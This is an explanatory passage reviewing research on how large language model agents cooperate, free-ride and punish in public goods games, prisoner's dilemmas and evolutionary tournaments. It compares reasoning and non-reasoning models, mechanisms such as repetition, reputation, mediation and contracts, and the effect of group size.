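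In *Corrupted by Reasoning*, Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025) measured both contributions and payoffs over 15 rounds of a game played by seven copies of one model. In each round, every agent received 20 tokens and decided how many to contribute to a pool, which grew by 60 percent before its members shared it equally. Agents also chose whether to join a group that allowed rewards and punishments. In that group, an agent could spend 1 token to reward another agent by raising its payoff by 1, or to punish it by lowering its payoff by 3. The prompt included the rules but no goal.

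An agent would earn 52 tokens per round if everyone contributed everything and nobody used sanctions, and 40 if nobody contributed. A free rider here is an agent that contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Average contribution | Free riders | Average payoff per round |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 48.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.7 | 0% | 46.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 14.3 | 0% | 45.7 |
| GPT-4o mini | 14.9 | 0% | 41.4 |
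| o3-mini, low effort | 9.3 | 7% | 43.7 |
| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 43.5 |
| o3-mini, medium effort | 11.1 | 0% | 41.5 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 39.8 |
| o3-mini, high effort | 12.6 | 30% | 37.0 |

The four ordinary models contributed more than any of the reasoning models. They also earned more on average, though GPT-4o mini earned less than three of the five reasoning setups. Of all the models, o1-mini free-rode the most, and its groups earned slightly less than they would have if nobody had contributed or punished anyone.

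The three versions of o3-mini are the same model at different effort settings. As effort rose, contributions increased, but payoffs fell because of punishment. If agents contribute c tokens on average and punish nobody, they earn 40 + 0.6c each. At high effort that would be 47.5 tokens, but they earned 37.0. Rewards only move tokens between agents, while each punishment destroys 4 tokens, so the missing 10.6 tokens correspond to between two and three punishments per agent per round. At low effort, only 1.9 tokens were missing. The high-effort result comes from a single run, as does o1-preview's, so it is weak evidence of a trend.

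Contributing 1 token returned 0.23 to the contributor if all seven agents were in the same group. A correlated reasoner would still contribute if each of the other six was linked to it with a probability above 0.56. The agents were all copies, but the prompts described the others as anonymous participants, so no agent had been told of the link. o1-mini explained its free riding by writing that contributing nothing would maximize its own payoff.

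The experiment used only one model per group, so it does not show what a free rider would earn among cooperators. Li and Shirado tested this by having mixed groups of GPT-4o and o1 play a public goods game for ten rounds. They told the models only that future interactions were uncertain. Within a mixed group, o1 earned more than GPT-4o because it contributed less. But groups with more o1 members earned less overall, and players in all-o1 groups averaged 740 points, compared with 3,932 in all-GPT-4o groups.

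When GPT-4o and o1 played together, GPT-4o contributed less over time and o1 contributed more. In groups with two of each model, contributions started at about 58 percent and ended below 50 percent. As in Wei Dai's tournament, the less cooperative type did better than the other type when they played together, but did worse when it played only with its own type.

### Repetition compared with other mechanisms

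Tewolde and colleagues also tested whether changes to the rules could restore cooperation. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2 at low effort, GPT-4o, Qwen3 30B, and Gemini 3 Flash with medium reasoning and with none. The models played the prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a small version of the Traveler's Dilemma, and a trust game in which one player decides whether to invest and the other whether to share the return.

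With repetition, the same players met again with probability 0.8 after each round and saw the results of the last three rounds. With reputation, players changed partners every round and saw the new partner's recent record. A fuller version of the reputation setup also showed the records of that partner's earlier partners.

The other two mechanisms needed outside enforcement. Under mediation, players could let a third party choose for them by a rule that everyone knew, such as cooperating only if all players had delegated their choice. Under contracts, players could agree on payments that depended on how each player acted. The models themselves proposed the mediators and contracts and voted on them.

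The first column of figures shows how much of the gain from full cooperation the models achieved on average in the four games. The other columns show payoffs per round in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection earns 1 and mutual cooperation earns 2.

| Mechanism | Share of possible gain, all games | All models | All models after selection | Gemini with reasoning | Gemini without reasoning |
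|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7% | 1.10 | 1.00 | 1.06 | 1.17 |
| Repetition | 59% | 1.77 | 1.98 | 1.77 | 1.77 |
| Reputation | 32% | 1.41 | – | 1.32 | 1.13 |
| Fuller reputation | 23% | 1.36 | – | 1.24 | 1.09 |
| Mediation | 70% | 1.83 | 2.00 | 1.94 | 2.00 |
| Contracts | 80% | 1.84 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |

All of these mechanisms can in theory support full cooperation among self-interested players, so the large differences between them surprised Tewolde and colleagues. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure* suggests that some mechanisms may be easier for a model to understand and use to make a good decision.

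Repetition comes closest to testing whether reasoning for longer raises an agent's own payoff in a repeated game. In one game, Gemini earned 1.772 per round with reasoning and 1.771 without it. The difference was also small in the other three repeated games, and neither version was consistently ahead. Each match-up ran only three times, so the experiment could have missed an effect of about 0.1 per round, but it rules out the large drops seen in early 2025.

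When players changed partners, reasoning may even have been a disadvantage. Tewolde and colleagues varied the chance of another round and the length of the visible record. Under the fuller version of reputation, Gemini earned more without reasoning than with it in four of the five settings, by as much as 0.68 per round. These results are also noisy, and with the shorter reputation record neither version of Gemini was reliably better.

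Repetition achieved 77 percent of the possible gain in the prisoner's dilemma and 89 percent in the trust game, but only about a third in the public goods game and the Traveler's Dilemma. In those two games, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round.

The "after selection" column shows the results if models that earn more become more common. In a single round, selection removes the remaining cooperators. In the repeated game, it removes models that fail to sustain cooperation, so average payoffs rise to almost 2. Most of the written justifications cited the model's own payoff, including when the model cooperated. Written reasoning can therefore support cooperation when a game continues. *The Memory Curse* (2026) gives an example from the Traveler's Dilemma, in which Llama 4 Scout reviewed 80 rounds of mutual cooperation and concluded that continuing was the safest choice.

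Changing the chance of another round to 0.7 or 0.9 had little effect on payoffs in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation is sustainable in this game whenever that chance is above 1/2, so the result does not show that the models ignored the future.

### When the future is short

Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) did test both sides of that threshold in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*. They used payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which grim trigger again sustains cooperation if the game continues with probability 1/2 or more. Each tournament in the table below began with 24 agents, two copies of each of ten classic strategies and two language models. After each of five phases, strategies that had earned more per move became more common. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini.

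| Chance of ending after each round | Gemini cooperated | GPT-4o mini cooperated | Gemini agents at the end | GPT-4o mini agents at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% | 2 | 3 |
| 25% | 77% | 87% | 2 | 2 |
| 75% | 2% | 96% | 16 | 0 |

Gemini stopped cooperating when the expected future became too short to sustain cooperation, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more and died out by the third phase. Yet Gemini's average score per move over the whole tournament was only slightly higher, at 2.21 compared with 2.17 for GPT-4o mini. Gemini's average was probably low because it includes later phases, when few cooperators were left to exploit. The final population was 16 Gemini agents and 8 agents playing suspicious tit for tat, which would all earn about 1 per move against one another.

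Cooperation rates alone did not predict success. In a tournament with a Bayesian strategy, a random strategy and three language models, GPT-4o mini and Claude 3 Haiku both cooperated on about 96 percent of moves. Both started with four agents, but GPT-4o mini ended with three and Claude with five. Claude cooperated again more readily after either side defected.

This study compared different models rather than different amounts of reasoning, and it ran each tournament only once. In a sample of their explanations, Gemini and GPT-4o mini both discussed the opponent's likely behavior about three quarters of the time. Gemini mentioned how long the game might last in 95 percent of explanations, compared with 76 percent for GPT-4o mini. The difference in play therefore seems to have more to do with how the models treated the future than with how often they considered their opponent. More capable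 models also cooperated more in the longer games. The less capable Gemini 1.5 Flash cooperated only 63 percent of the time when the chance of ending was 10 percent.

Some reasoning models still treat a repeated game as a series of separate games. *SODE* (2026) reports that they often defected because they calculated the expected payoff of only one turn, even when this lowered their long-run payoff. They ended up close to mutual cooperation with generous opponents and close to mutual defection with extortionate ones, which keep the larger share of the gains. Ordinary models responded less to the difference between these opponents. Refusing to cooperate with an extortionate opponent could be a sensible policy if it discouraged extortion, but a calculation limited to one turn leaves out that benefit.

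### Known and hidden last rounds

Models could also use extra reasoning for backward induction when they know which round is last. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (2026) tested 25 models in ten-round cooperation games. Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 cooperated at least 99 percent of the time in the first round and about 57 percent in the last. People in similar experiments usually cooperate 10 to 20 percent of the time in the last round.

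Gemini 3 models often mentioned trust and reputation through round nine, then wrote about strategy and defection in round ten. The level-1 players in the earlier ten-round example also defected only in the last round, and they earned 19 each out of a possible 20. The models had probably read about backward induction, but there is little sign that they applied it all the way back to the first round.

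A correlated reasoner playing a copy of itself would also cooperate in the last round. However, the Claude models' reasoning referred to fairness and mutual benefit, and they may not have been inclined to apply backward induction.

When models do not know which round is last, cooperation need not decline. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs* (2026), every game lasted 15 rounds, but the players saw only the current round number. They could also send each other messages. Average cooperation stayed between 89 and 95 percent throughout.

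### Thinking before the game starts

A model can also do all its reasoning in advance by writing a strategy that a program then follows. *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025) introduced such a test for GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Each model wrote aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma and translated them into code. Simulated populations then evolved until only one of the three attitudes remained.

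*Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (Zúñiga Bolívar, 2026) repeated the test with four newer models. Matches lasted 1,000 rounds, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Each population had 12 members, and each condition ran 500 times. When the three attitudes started out equally common, cooperative strategies took over most often for 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. Aggressive strategies took over in 2 to 27 percent of runs, less than the 33 percent expected by chance.

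In one condition, the model criticized and rewrote its strategies before play. This tests additional deliberation by the same model and measures payoffs directly. The table compares results before and after rewriting.

| Model | Aggressive payoff as a share of cooperative payoff | Aggressive takeovers from an equal start | Aggressive takeovers from a two-thirds majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 61% → 91% | 2% → 23% | 12% → 59% |
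| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 51% → 82% | 2% → 21% | 24% → 56% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 81% → 93% | 14% → 27% | 36% → 62% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 45% → 58% | 2% → 4% | 22% → 28% |

Zúñiga Bolívar warns that rewriting can make aggressive strategies more viable. This is true of the strategies labelled aggressive, but Claude's improved largely by becoming less aggressive. The gap in cooperation rates between its cooperative and aggressive strategies shrank from 56 percentage points to 16. When two of its aggressive strategies played each other, their average payoff rose from 1.00 to 2.43, not far below the 3 from full cooperation. A takeover by the rewritten strategies would therefore do much less harm than one by the originals. The improvement was far smaller for the other three models, whose aggressive strategies earned between 1.07 and 2.16 against each other after rewriting.

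Errors had a more consistent effect than extra deliberation. When each move had a 10 percent chance of being reversed, aggressive takeovers from an equal start became more common for all 12 combinations. The models also differed greatly, but each translated its own strategies into code, so some of the differences may reflect programming ability.

### Groups of hundreds

Punishing a defector is harder in a large group. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had three models write selfish and collective strategies for three 20-round games, then tested the strategies in groups of up to 256. The models used low reasoning effort throughout, so the study shows the effect of group size but not of longer reasoning.

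In another simulation, 512 users tended to copy the model and attitude of users who earned more. The table shows the total payoff they eventually reached, on a scale from 0 percent for the lowest possible total to 100 percent for the highest.

| Game | Groups of 4 | Groups of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Contributing to a shared pot | 65% | 4% |
| Contributing to avert a disaster | 57% | 23% |
| Harvesting a shared resource | 91% | 15% |

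Selfish strategies dominated in the larger groups. Players saw only how many others had cooperated in the previous round, so they could not punish a particular defector. A small group is also more likely to consist entirely of cooperators, whose high payoffs then encourage others to copy them.

Players contribute to a shared pot, which doubles before they divide it. A player gets back half of their own contribution in a group of four but only about 3 percent in a group of 64. Group size would matter much less if the players' choices were linked. If each other player follows one's own choice with probability b, contributing in a single round gives a higher payoff than not contributing when b is above 0.33 in a group of four and above 0.49 in a group of 64. The threshold never rises above 1/2, however large the group. The strategies in this study could not use such a link because they had no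 information about who else was in their group.
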